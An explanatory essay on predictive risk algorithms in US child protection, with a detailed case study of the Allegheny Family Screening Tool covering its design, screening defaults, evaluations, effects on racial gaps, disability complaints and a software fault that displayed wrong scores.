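# Algorithms in Child Protection: Supporting or Replacing Professional Judgement

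## How child protection decisions are made and what an algorithm can do in them

Child protection agencies are public bodies that receive reports of suspected abuse or neglect, decide which reports to investigate, and offer or impose help. In the most serious cases they ask a court to take a child from the parents. For most of their history the agencies relied on the judgement of trained workers. American agencies began to adopt formal risk assessment in the 1990s, and in 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania started using computed risk scores, according to StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* Such scores are still uncommon. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency responsible for child welfare, held a round table on them in December 2025 that 21 state and local agencies attended. Only four of the states represented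 had counties that used one. ACF wants more agencies to use them, and OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists eight states, the District of Columbia and a tribal nation that will pilot the technology.

What a score can do depends on the decision it enters, and one report of harm can pass through half a dozen decisions.

### One referral, from hotline to court

Suppose a teacher calls a child protection hotline about a six-year-old who has come to school hungry all week and has a bruise on one arm. *How the Child Welfare System Works* (Children's Bureau, 2020), a federal overview, describes the usual steps in the United States, though procedures vary by state. A hotline worker writes down what the teacher knows and creates a referral, the term for a report of suspected maltreatment.

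*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how one large county in the western United States handles referrals. A hotline supervisor reads each referral and sends emergencies, such as an infant locked in a car, straight to the caseworker on duty or the police. The supervisor also closes calls that allege no maltreatment. Most of the rest go to a screening team of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers, which meets for an hour in the morning or the afternoon.

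The team can screen the referral in, which commits the agency to an investigation or a milder assessment, or screen it out. The legal threshold for screening in is low. The report must contain enough information to act on, and the situation must fall within the state's definition of abuse or neglect. American agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in fiscal 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent of them, down from 57.6 percent in 2017, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the federal statistics.

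If the team wrongly screens out the teacher's call, no caseworker sees the child, and the agency may next hear of the family from a hospital. If it wrongly screens the call in, the family goes through an investigation that Haim and Vaithianathan describe as burdensome and often stigmatising. The first error puts more pressure on an agency, because a missed child can die, and the publicity that follows gives staff a reason to investigate too much. People who report concerns also have a reason to report too much, since they may be liable for failing to report.

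After a screen-in, a caseworker responds within hours or days. The caseworker may talk to the parents and the family doctor, and to the child alone. Where the risk looks low, some jurisdictions use an "alternative response", in which the caseworker assesses what the family needs and makes no finding about whether abuse took place. Otherwise the caseworker decides whether the evidence substantiates the allegation. Of the children whom agencies investigated or assessed in fiscal 2024, 15.8 percent (532,228) were officially counted as victims and 56.2 percent had an unsubstantiated finding. A wrong finding can put a parent's name on a state registry that some employers search in background checks, or lead the agency to close the file on a child who is being hurt.

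These findings are an unreliable measure of harm. Child Welfare Monitor points out that New Jersey's official victim rate was 1.2 per 1,000 children and Maine's was 15.4, and that Maine is unlikely to have more than ten times as much maltreatment. States differ in their definitions, standards of proof and screening habits, and these differences carry over into any statistical tool built from agency records.

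The agency must then decide whether to open a continuing case. Expected future harm matters as much as the finding in this decision. The Children's Bureau sorts the options by perceived risk. A caseworker may close even a substantiated case if the incident seems to be a one-off, or may refer the family to voluntary help with problems such as child care or addiction. If the risk is higher and the parents refuse services, the agency can ask a juvenile court to order those services. Opening an unnecessary case puts demands on the parents and takes up a programme place that another family could have used, while failing to open a needed case can leave a child in a home that is getting worse.

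A court decides whether to remove a child from home, although the agency can remove a child in immediate danger before the hearing. The judge hears evidence, decides whether maltreatment occurred, and may order the removal or affirm one the agency has already made. In fiscal 2024, 167,730 children entered foster care (Child Trends, 2026). A further hearing on the child's long-term future should follow within twelve months. The plan for most children is to return home. If that fails, a court may terminate parental rights, which permanently ends the parents' legal tie to the child and allows adoption.

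By this stage both errors are severe. In *Predictive analytics in child protection*, Eileen Munro (2019), a British scholar of social policy, describes them as leaving a child in danger and removing a child who would not have been harmed. Munro also points out that once a child has been removed, nobody can observe whether the predicted harm would have happened at home. When an agency wrongly leaves a child with a low rating at home, it learns of the mistake only if someone reports the family again.

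### Three ways to judge risk

At each of these steps, someone has to decide how likely future harm is. The oldest method is clinical judgement, a trained worker's own assessment of a case, based on interviews, records, experience and discussion with colleagues. In the teacher's case, a worker might consider the bruise and the hunger together, remember a similar family, and talk to a colleague who once visited the home.

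An actuarial tool is a checklist whose items carry fixed points that add up to a risk level. The best-known family of these tools, Structured Decision Making (SDM), covers several steps, from the first response to the return of a child from care. A worker answers each item, so two workers who visit the same home can produce different totals. Haim and Vaithianathan write that agencies in different states typically use the same SDM point values without checking them against local cases.

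A predictive risk model does not use most of the worker's answers. It computes a score from records the authorities already hold, such as earlier referrals, using weights that its developers fitted to past cases. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the score runs from 1 to 20 and leaves out the narrative of the current referral, so the teacher's account of the bruise has no effect on it. Two families with the same history would get the same score even if one caller described a missing coat and the other a broken arm. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the prediction does not fully correspond to the legal standard for screening, which concerns what someone has alleged.

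Databases seldom record harm itself, so developers have models predict a recorded event instead, such as a new referral or a removal. In *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024) trained four models to predict removal, using Danish records of 195,639 referrals of 102,309 children. Their best model had an "area under the curve" above 87 percent. Roughly, this means that given a random child whom the authorities removed and a random child whom they did not, the model gives the removed child the higher score about 87 times in 100. This is strong performance, but it measures how well the model predicts officials' decisions, which include both kinds of error.

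ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a federal issue brief that promotes predictive models, describes them as more accurate and consistent than manual checklists, and far less work to use. It lists uses well beyond the hotline, including supervising open investigations and matching children with foster carers.

### Why statistics often predict better, and what that leaves open

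The case for such tools rests on one of the older findings in psychology. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, gathered 136 studies that compared clinical and mechanical predictions made from the same information about a person. A clinical prediction comes from someone thinking the case over, perhaps with colleagues, while a mechanical one comes from a fixed procedure such as an equation. The mechanical method was almost always as good or better. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later found that across studies of health and behaviour, mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in only 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

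Child welfare seems to fit the pattern. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* cites a review of seven instruments in which the actuarial ones predicted better than those built on expert consensus. Errors and inconsistency in human judgement are the likely reasons. *Using risk factor statistics in decision-making* (Søbjerg, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) collects evidence that caseworkers overlook relevant facts, give weight to irrelevant ones and favour information that confirms an earlier view. In one New Zealand study, social workers shared the same definitions of risk and safety but still assessed children differently because some were more cautious than others. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's human services department, told StateScoop, "The gut isn't just that good at this". An equation at least treats the same inputs the same way every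 time.

The finding is solid, but it is narrower than that remark. Grove and Meehl compared ways of combining the same set of data. At a hotline, the worker and the model have different data, since the model uses years of records that nobody could read in a one-hour meeting and the worker has the phone call. A person also has to gather facts, for example by visiting the home, before they can be combined.

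Prediction is also only one part of a decision. Søbjerg and colleagues distinguish a professional judgement, which is a conclusion reached by weighing evidence about a client in the light of professional knowledge, from a decision, which is the choice of one course of action over another. They are enthusiastic about statistics but still hold that social workers should make the decisions. Before a court can remove the six-year-old, it has to establish what happened and whether that meets the legal definition of maltreatment. It also needs some reason to think that foster care would leave this child better off, which a forecast of what happens at home cannot provide. More data cannot settle how many needless removals are worth one prevented injury, because that is a question about values. The question arises for every tool with a cut-off, since a lower cut-off catches more of the children who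 will come to harm but flags more of those who will not.

### Who decides, and when

Some agencies use computers to do more than inform people who are already dealing with a report. In *Predictive Analytics In Child Welfare*, Lanier and Gibbs examine Birth Match, a policy that opens a case on a newborn when a birth certificate matches old child protection records. Paul Lanier and other colleagues had earlier studied the policy as an ethical problem, and their case study shows two features that separate such innovations from older practice.

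One feature is whether computer output augments the worker's clinical judgement or replaces it. Lanier and Gibbs ask whether the goal is "to replace social workers with computers" or to design tools that help them. The other feature is a proactive goal, meaning that the agency selects families by predicted risk before anyone has reported harm to the child. Prediction alone does not make a policy proactive, because the caseworker who handles the teacher's call is also predicting. But that caseworker is responding to a bruise the teacher saw, whereas under Birth Match the newborn may have no visible injury and no one may have reported harm.

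Birth Match has both features, but neither requires the other. From 2019 to 2023, Nebraska required its hotline to accept every report from a medical professional about a child aged five or under. That rule took a decision away from the screener without using a computer or a prediction, and it applied only after a report. Conversely, a midwife who worries about a pregnant patient and arranges extra visits is acting proactively on clinical judgement alone.

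There are four combinations. A score can inform a worker who is screening a report, as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool does at that county's hotline. After a report, a rule can also let a checklist total decide the outcome, whatever the worker thinks. Before any report, a score can help an outreach worker choose which new parents to offer help. A computer match can also start an official case before any report and before any person has considered the family, as happens with Birth Match. Someone can object to one feature without objecting to the other. A person who thinks workers should always have the final say may accept a proactive offer of home visits. Someone who distrusts surveillance will dislike a proactive list even if a social worker reads every name on it.

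### Why early prediction flags so many families wrongly

Proactive policies have a statistical handicap, and it comes from the base rate: the share of families in the population where harm would in fact follow. Two properties of the tool matter as well. Sensitivity is the share of those harmful cases that the tool flags. The false positive rate is the share of all the other families that it flags by mistake. Together they give the figure a caseworker needs, which is the chance that a flagged family is one where harm would follow:

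share of flagged families where harm would follow = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)]

Munro gives the example of a hypothetical instrument with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent, applied at base rates of 40 and 10 percent. The last row below extends Munro's example to a base rate of 1 percent. Each row starts from 1,000 families.

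| Base rate | Families where harm would follow | Of these, flagged | Other families flagged by mistake | Share of flagged families where harm would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 360 | 120 | 75% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 198 | 4% |

The instrument is equally good in every row. In the top row, which resembles a group of families the agency already has reason to worry about, three in four flags are correct. In the bottom row, which resembles screening of the general population, about one in 23 flags is correct.

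With a stricter cut-off, most flags can still be wrong, and the tool misses more of the families where harm would follow. Suppose the agency screens 1,000 families at the 1 percent base rate, and that raising the cut-off lowers the false positive rate to 5 percent but also lowers sensitivity to 50 percent. The tool now flags about 55 families. Harm would follow in five of them, roughly one in eleven, and in another five that the tool misses.

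Deaths are far rarer still. Lanier and Gibbs give a rate of 23 maltreatment deaths per 100,000 children under one. Applied to 100,000 infants, Munro's imaginary instrument would flag about 21 of the 23 who die and nearly 20,000 others, so about one flag in a thousand would be right. Lanier and Gibbs therefore ask how many false positives society will tolerate.

For less extreme harm, the base rate depends on the source of the data. *Detection of unsafety in families with parental and/or child developmental problems* puts the number of children maltreated each year in the Netherlands at 34 per 1,000 based on official reports and 99 per 1,000 based on self-reports. Even the higher estimate is below 10 percent. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) favour predictive models for prevention, but in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* they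 treat the low rate as a central difficulty, because a programme must serve many families to produce a detectable change in maltreatment.

How much a false positive matters depends on what the flag triggers. Offering 198 families a home visit they don't need mostly wastes money. An investigation is more serious, and even a record can do harm. Munro describes an English trial of a national children's database in which a head teacher illegally used the database to turn away applicants who had a history with social services.

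### Four roles for a computer's output

The distinction between "augment" and "replace" is too coarse for comparing real systems, because a human can remain in the process in several ways. Four roles cover the main possibilities.

| Role | What the output does | How a worker can reach a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory score | It appears beside the other information on the case | By using or ignoring it, with no reasons required |
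| Default with override | It sets the outcome unless someone steps in | By recording a reason, or getting a supervisor to record one |
| Automatic trigger | It starts an official action, such as an assessment, with no prior human decision on that family | Only afterwards, once the action has begun |
| Determinative output | A law or rule attaches the outcome to it | By correcting a wrong input; the worker has no power to depart from the result |

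If the teacher's school were in a county with an advisory score, the screening team might see a score of 17 and could still close the referral. If the score set a default, a caseworker would visit the house unless a supervisor recorded a reason not to. With an automatic trigger, the caseworker would visit without a meeting beforehand, but could still conclude that nothing was wrong. A determinative output goes furthest because it sets the official result. One tool can have more than one of these roles. For example, an agency might treat the highest scores as a default and the rest as advisory.

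Officials and developers nearly always call their tools "decision support". ACF presents predictive models as support for staff. Allegheny County, responding to press and reported government scrutiny, has said that its staff make the ultimate decisions (Route Fifty, *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare*, 2026). Jason Baron, an economist at Duke University who tested a model in another Pennsylvania county, told StateScoop that it is "purely meant to complement" human expertise. The label describes how the tools are meant to be used, and there is no reason to doubt that intention. But a tool's role in practice depends on what workers do with it and what happens to those who disagree with it.

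Munro explains how an advisory score can become something like a default without any change in the rules. If a child dies, a worker who followed the score can point to it, while one who went against it has to defend a personal judgement after the outcome is known. The more an agency punishes mistakes, the safer it feels to follow the score. Automation bias, the tendency to follow computer output even when other available information shows it to be wrong, may add to this pressure. Munro draws the evidence for this bias from aviation and medicine, and infers only that it may occur in child protection too.

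The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, or discounting computer output even where it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Thea Snow of the British innovation foundation Nesta illustrates both failures with Molly, an invented London social worker, in *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (Supporting Families, 2019). In one scene, a child has had bruises on her arms and legs for three weeks, but the tool gives a low rating. Molly shows automation bias by closing the case despite her misgivings. In another scene, she ignores the tool because she trusts her fifteen years of experience more than a computer.

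Snow describes two further scenes that show why it is hard to tell from an agency's files how a tool affects decisions. In both, Molly escalates a case that the tool rated low. The first time, she has telephoned the mother and heard what sounds like acute psychosis, which a statistical model would probably miss. The second time, neighbours have reported shouting, and Molly has heard that morning about a child who died after similar reports. A log of overrides would record both decisions in the same way, although the first came from good judgement and the second from a vivid memory. Agreement with the tool is also ambiguous, because a worker who follows the score every time may be deferring to it or may have reached the same view alone. To separate these possibilities, researchers need cases in which the score was wrong, or a group of workers who decided without it.

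## The Allegheny Family Screening Tool: a risk score at the hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has about 1.2 million residents, started using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016. The tool computes a risk score for hotline staff who are deciding whether to investigate a report about a child. According to the county Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, it was the first of its kind in child welfare. The county chose its developers through a competition that began in 2014. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the winning team, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California. Both have since co-written some of the main research on how well the tool works.

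The team chose to score families when someone reports a concern, and not at the birth of every child, so the AFST is not a proactive policy. (The county's later programme for newborns uses a separate model.)

### Which reports get a score, and from what data

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) describes the two kinds of report in Pennsylvania. Child protective services (CPS) reports allege physical, sexual or other abuse, and the county must investigate every one. General protective services (GPS) reports concern risks such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and the county may investigate or close them. In 2017, 79 percent of referrals were GPS. If the teacher in the earlier example reported only that the six-year-old came to school hungry, the call would probably be a GPS referral. If the teacher alleged that a parent had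 caused the bruise, it could become a CPS referral, in which case the score would have no part in the decision to investigate.

Before 2016 the county had no risk assessment tool at the hotline. Screeners could look up family members in a data warehouse that links records from many public agencies, but they had little guidance on how to use what they found. In an April 2024 paper, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that screeners had been investigating almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and closing one in four of the highest-risk ones.

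A screener now records the allegation, checks names against the warehouse, adds other members of the household and reviews the family's history before running the AFST. The program computes a score from 1 to 20 for each child in the home, whether or not the caller named that child as a victim, and uses only the highest score.

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick et al., 2019) lists the inputs to the second version of the tool, which the county launched in November 2018. The developers cut 451 variables to 126 using LASSO, a form of regression that discards variables that add little. Many of the remaining variables count the family's earlier contacts with the agency, such as referrals in the past year or cases opened in the past 18 months. Others record time in the county jail, juvenile probation, and use of behavioural health services, which include treatment for mental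 illness and addiction. Birth records supply the mother's age and education, whether she smoked, and whether Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for the delivery. The model also uses local poverty rates, but not race.

The second version also added the type of allegation, which most such models leave out. Screeners had always relied heavily on the allegation, and the developers thought that omitting it had made the first version less credible to screeners. The model would now include the teacher's call as a category, such as neglect, but would still lack the details of what the teacher saw.

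### A forecast of removal

The first version of the tool used two models. One estimated the chance that a court would remove the child within two years, and the other the chance that someone would report the child again after the county closed a referral. The screener saw whichever score was higher. The developers dropped the second model because repeated calls can come from a custody dispute, and because Black families are most over-represented at the referral stage. Screeners had also found that many of the cases it scored highly did not seem worth investigating. Since November 2018 the tool has predicted only removal.

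The developers built the second version from 45,801 child records from referrals made between 2010 and 2014, all of which the county had investigated. They fitted the model to about 70 percent of the records and tested it on the rest. The score ranks children by predicted risk in twenty equal bands, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5 percent. About 55 percent of referrals with that score ended in a placement outside the home within two years. The area under the curve, a measure of ranking accuracy, was 76 percent overall, 74 percent for Black children and 77 percent for other children. The developers had reported slightly higher figures for the first version but later acknowledged that these were inflated, because siblings could appear in both the training and test data.

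As of September 2026, the county's web page still describes the tool as in use. According to the page, the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the technical documents describe a narrower outcome, the court-ordered removal of the child. The page gives no version number or cut-offs, and the county's April 2024 paper remains the fullest recent account of the rules.

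### Advisory at some scores, a default at others

What a screener sees depends on the score and on the children's ages. Under the rules in the 2024 paper, a GPS referral can go one of three ways:

- **Score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 in the home.** The screen shows the words "high-risk protocol" and no number. The software sets the decision to "screen in". A supervisor can change it.
- **Score of 1 to 12, with every child aged seven or over.** The screen shows "low-risk protocol", again with no number, and the software sets the decision to "screen out". A supervisor can change this too.
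- **Any other combination.** The screener sees the number on a bar that runs from green to red. The software sets no default, and the screener makes a recommendation to a supervisor.

If the six-year-old's referral scored 18, the county would investigate unless a supervisor decided otherwise. According to the developers' report, the supervisor must justify in writing any decision to close such a referral. At a score of 17, staff would see the number and decide for themselves whether to investigate. The same would apply at a score of 5, because the child is too young for the low-risk protocol. In the terms used earlier, the score is advisory for some families and a default with override for others.

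These rules have changed several times. The first version had a "mandatory" screen-in for the highest scores, although supervisors could override it. The second version added the low-risk protocol as a recommendation that screeners could reject without a supervisor's approval. At first it covered only referrals that scored 10 or less and in which every child was at least 12, about 4 percent of the total. The county widened it to its present range in October 2019. By then the high-risk protocol covered about a quarter of the children in GPS referrals, even though scores of 18 to 20 make up only 15 percent of the scale. One high-scoring child puts the whole household under the high-risk protocol.

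Supervisors override the defaults fairly often, including about a quarter of the mandatory screen-ins during the tool's early period. Later figures come from *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), which compares the year from October 2019 with a period before the tool existed. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince scored the older referrals retroactively so that they could compare similar families.

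| Risk group | Role of the score | Screened in, 2015–16 (no tool) | Screened in, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | Default: close | 31% | 19% |
| Other scores of 1–9 | Advisory | 36% | 27% |
| Other scores of 10–14 | Advisory | 47% | 40% |
| Other scores of 15–20 (mostly 15–17) | Advisory | 52% | 53% |
| High-risk protocol | Default: investigate | 51% | 82% |

In 2019–20, staff departed from the default for 18 percent of the children under the high-risk protocol and 19 percent of those under the low-risk protocol.

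Before the tool, screeners investigated the groups in the bottom two rows at about the same rate. Afterwards, the rate barely changed for the group with a high score and no default, but rose by 31 points for the group with a default. Some of that difference may reflect the higher risk in the group with a default, and the table does not adjust for other changes between the two periods. But after Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for differences in the families and for the pandemic, the rise under the high-risk protocol was still 21 points, and the group just below it showed no significant change. The default seems to have increased investigations much more than the score did. The score did have some influence as advice, since screeners closed more of the lower-scoring referrals than before.

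The county describes the tool as decision support, which is accurate for a score of 17. At 18, a supervisor still has the final say, but now anyone who wants to leave the family alone needs a reason. How well staff choose when to override the tool is a separate question. Researchers later studied it with the help of a fault that had displayed some wrong scores during the first year.

According to the county, investigators and later caseworkers do not see the tool's score, so it cannot directly affect a finding of maltreatment or a request to remove a child. It can affect removals indirectly, because staff are more likely to find grounds for removal in a family they investigate.

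### Did screening improve?

The county commissioned Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the tool. Both evaluations compared General Protective Services (GPS) referrals before and after the county introduced the tool, and neither was a randomised trial.

The 2019 evaluation covered about 31,000 children from the period before the tool and 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted a screen-in as accurate if the county took further action after investigating or if someone reported the child again within two months. Adjusted for changes in the mix of cases, the share of accurate screen-ins rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent, or roughly 24 more children a month. The gain faded somewhat over time. Almost all of it was among white children, whose unadjusted rate rose from 39 to 46 percent, while the rate for Black children stayed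 at 47 percent.

A screen-out counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. The share of accurate screen-outs fell from 85.0 to 84.3 percent, a change too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The tool didn't make screeners significantly more consistent with one another either, though only 11 of them had handled enough referrals in both periods to compare. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince concluded that the tool had a modest positive effect on some outcomes. But the county had changed other rules at the same time. In particular, it had stopped requiring a home visit before a screening decision for children aged four to six, the group in which the accuracy of screen-outs fell most.

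The 2023 evaluation examined the later version and followed children for 180 days. It used CPS referrals as a comparison because staff investigate all of them regardless of score. If an outcome changed equally for both kinds of referral, something other than the tool probably caused the change.

The comparison weakens one of the more favorable results, the drop in removals. Removals within 180 days fell by a third in both groups, from 8.0 to 5.3 percent after GPS screen-ins and from 4.4 to 2.9 percent after CPS referrals. The share of investigated families for whom the county opened a case fell by about a fifth in both groups.

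Other results were stronger. Among GPS referrals that the county closed, the chance that a new report within 180 days would lead to a case fell from 6.5 to 3.8 percent, with no such fall for CPS referrals. The drop suggests that screeners had become better at choosing which families to leave alone, and it is the best evidence in either evaluation that the tool made screening safer. But the comparison period ended three years before the new version began, and the pandemic started five months into the period under study. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince say that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of the pandemic or the accompanying policy changes.

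Both evaluations also measure what callers and officials did, so neither shows how many of these children were actually harmed.

### Black and white families

About half of the county's referrals involve a Black child, although only 13.5 percent of residents are Black. Critics feared that a model built on the county's records would make this imbalance worse. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) found the opposite. The paper discloses that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and still work with the county. The county did not commission the study.

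The researchers used 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, before the pandemic. Before the tool, referrals of Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than referrals of white children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31 percent, once the tool was in use. Among families with the same score and similar referrals, a gap of 6.4 points shrank by 3.1, or 48 percent. The largest change came at scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6 points, or 65 percent. This fits the earlier evidence about defaults, since a preset decision leaves screeners less room to treat similar families differently.

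For removals, the researchers combined comparisons before and after the tool's introduction, between Black and white children, and between GPS and CPS referrals. The last comparison removes any trend in racial gaps that affected both kinds of referral. They estimate that the tool reduced the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 percentage points, about 48 percent of its earlier size. This estimate is less certain than the screening results because it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

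A smaller gap could still leave children worse off if the county achieved it by ignoring Black children in danger or by investigating more white families for no reason. The researchers therefore counted a referral as a false negative if staff closed it and a child entered foster care within six months. False negatives fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of referrals for Black children and from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for white children. False positives, where staff investigated and no child entered care in that time, fell by about 4 percent for both groups. But they rose among the highest-risk families, because the default led staff to investigate many more of them. Such investigations may still help a family by leading to services, as Rittenhouse and colleagues argue, but their data do not show this.

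The results are encouraging but less settled than the county suggests. In the paper's year-by-year analysis, the screening gap shrank when the county introduced the tool and then partly returned, except among referrals with the highest scores. The county's 2024 paper cites an earlier version of the study, in which the gap for the highest-risk referrals fell by 83 percent; in the later version, it fell by 65 percent. The county's paper also cites a 32 percent reduction in the screening gap from the second Stanford evaluation, but that change, from 5.0 to 3.4 points, was not statistically significant. Together, the studies give good reason to think that the tool did not widen racial gaps in screening and that the high-risk default narrowed them.

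### Does accuracy create a duty to use the tool?

Before launch, the county requested an ethical review from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley. Their main argument in *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017) is that if the model makes fewer errors than the alternatives, a county that declines to use it has to justify the extra errors. Screeners will make these decisions with or without a model, and some will be wrong. Fewer errors mean fewer families under needless suspicion and fewer children left in danger. Dare and Gambrill write that it is "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against the most accurate instrument.

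Evidence from California suggests that predictive models identify high-risk children better than the main alternative, the SDM checklist. In a study that the county cites, researchers compared the 7 percent of children rated at highest risk by a model like Allegheny's with the 7 percent rated at highest risk by the checklist. Of the model's group, 74.9 percent later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of the checklist's group. The model's group also had more than twice the rate of substantiated abuse.

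All of these outcomes are official decisions, as in the Danish study of removals. If officials have removed children from some kinds of families too readily, a model that reproduces their pattern will look accurate. The inputs make this problem worse because many of them count earlier contacts with the same agency. If the county opens a case on a family without good reason and someone reports the family again within 18 months, that case is part of the record from which the tool computes the new score.

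To address this concern, the developers linked referrals to records the agency does not control, from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which treats most children in the county. After a referral that met the high-risk criteria, the odds of a hospital visit were 73 percent higher for any injury and 46 percent higher for an injury classed as abusive than after other referrals. Higher scores were also associated with a greater chance of a death or near-death. These links would be unlikely if the score captured only official habits.

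But the hospital test has weaknesses. The odds of abusive injury were 23 percent higher after a high-risk referral for Black children, compared with 60 percent higher for other children. Vaithianathan and colleagues also included cancer as a placebo, since maltreatment does not cause it. They found no significant link for all children together, but among non-Black children the odds of a cancer visit were 68 percent higher after a high-risk referral, as large an increase as for abusive injury. The link between the score and hospital records may therefore partly reflect something more general, such as how often families use that hospital. It is fair to conclude that removal is a partial proxy for harm, but nobody has shown how good a proxy it is.

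Dare and Gambrill anticipated part of the objection. They compared the AFST with predictive policing, in which biased records of past stops can lead to more stops of young Black men. They thought the AFST was different because a high score leads staff to look more closely at the family, which can correct a mistaken score, and to help with any problems they find. This works only if families experience the closer look as help, which is hard when an investigation can lead to a child being removed.

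The comparison with unaided judgement still counts in the tool's favour. The human screeners who preceded the tool learned their habits in the same system, and their decisions showed a larger racial gap. A critic who rejects the score because of biased history therefore cannot assume that unaided judgement is free of it. This is a reason to show screeners the best available forecast, but it doesn't establish whether a score of 18 should set a default, or whether 18 is the right cut-off. Dare and Gambrill also made their approval conditional on trained staff, continued monitoring, adequate funding and services that work. They compared better prediction without effective help to diagnosing more asthma and then not treating it.

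### Design choices and disability

Gerchick and colleagues, at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argue that the tool's technical design contains policy decisions. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both organisations, summarises their objections as risk by association, excessive data collection and the lack of a way to amend old data. According to the developers' own documents, the program uses the highest score in the household, so one child's history can trigger the default for all the children. The documents also list several variables that record whether a person was ever in the county jail or on juvenile probation, so a mother who was on probation at 15 cannot change that entry.

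Each of these choices can be defended. Using the highest score makes sense if the aim is to miss as few endangered children as possible, and old records may improve the forecast. But another county could reasonably decide that adolescent offences should expire, and no measure of accuracy could show that it was wrong. In seven discussion groups that Stapleton and colleagues held with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, participants objected to wider surveillance and thought the money would do more good if families received it directly. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replies that many of the concerns did not appear justified and that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps, which answers the worry about bias but leaves open whether the money should go to families.

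The sharpest dispute concerns disability. Behavioural health records can reveal that a parent has a mental illness or an addiction. The second version of the tool dropped most of the detailed fields from these records because the diagnostic categories had changed, but the developers planned to bring the information back in another form. The model kept indicators of whether someone had used behavioural health services and how recently.

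An Associated Press (AP) investigation brought the issue to national attention through the case of the Hackney family. As Youth Today reports, the authorities took the couple's eight-month-old daughter after she arrived at a hospital severely dehydrated and malnourished. The parents and their lawyer believe that the tool may have flagged them because of their disabilities. The case is weak evidence about the score's effect, since a hospital report about a baby in that condition would very likely have led to an investigation anyway. The lawyer filed a complaint of disability discrimination with the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, and filed or assisted with similar claims for two other families, according to the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*

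Two people told the AP that the department's civil rights attorneys had cited the AP's reporting when urging them to file such complaints, according to the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023). Accounts differ on how far the department went. *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023), an AP story in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, described "scrutiny", while an AP explainer on Beaver County Radio referred to an investigation of one Pennsylvania county.

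The developers reply that their work is transparent and their models are public. The county says that staff make every decision and that investigators never see the score. That is a good answer to the charge that an algorithm takes children from disabled parents, but a less complete one about investigations. At a score of 18 or above, the software makes the initial decision, and a parent's history of treatment is part of the calculation. If officials were too quick to remove children from disabled parents in the past, the model would have learned from those removals too.

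No outcome of the complaints appears to have become public, and the county continues to use the tool.

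## How Allegheny's call screeners overrode the score, including when it was wrong

The power to override a score protects families only if staff use it in the right cases. Researchers can seldom test whether they do, because deliberately giving a child protection hotline false scores would be unethical. But a software fault in Allegheny County gave staff false scores during the tool's first 17 months, from August 2016 to December 2017.

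### The fault

When a screener ran the tool, some of its live database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier referrals could be scored as if it had none. The county later found the problem, fixed it and let researchers study it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score that staff saw with the score the model gave when rerun on the right inputs. A "correct" score here is one calculated from the right inputs, and it can still be a poor forecast for a particular child.

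Most displayed scores were wrong, usually by a little. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in an expanded version of the paper, counted 10,946 scored referrals that staff were free to close. The displayed score was too low in 5,836, too high in 2,652 and correct in 2,458. Only about one in ten scores was off by more than five points. Some of the small differences arose only because the adults listed on a case can change after the first call.

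The fault had a larger effect on the "mandatory" flag, which marked families with a removal score of 18 or more. The flag should have appeared on 2,849 referrals but was missing from 1,958 of them. It appeared wrongly on 41 others.

These errors allowed a simple test of whether screeners just followed the displayed score. If they did, they would treat all referrals with the same displayed score alike, whatever the correct score was.

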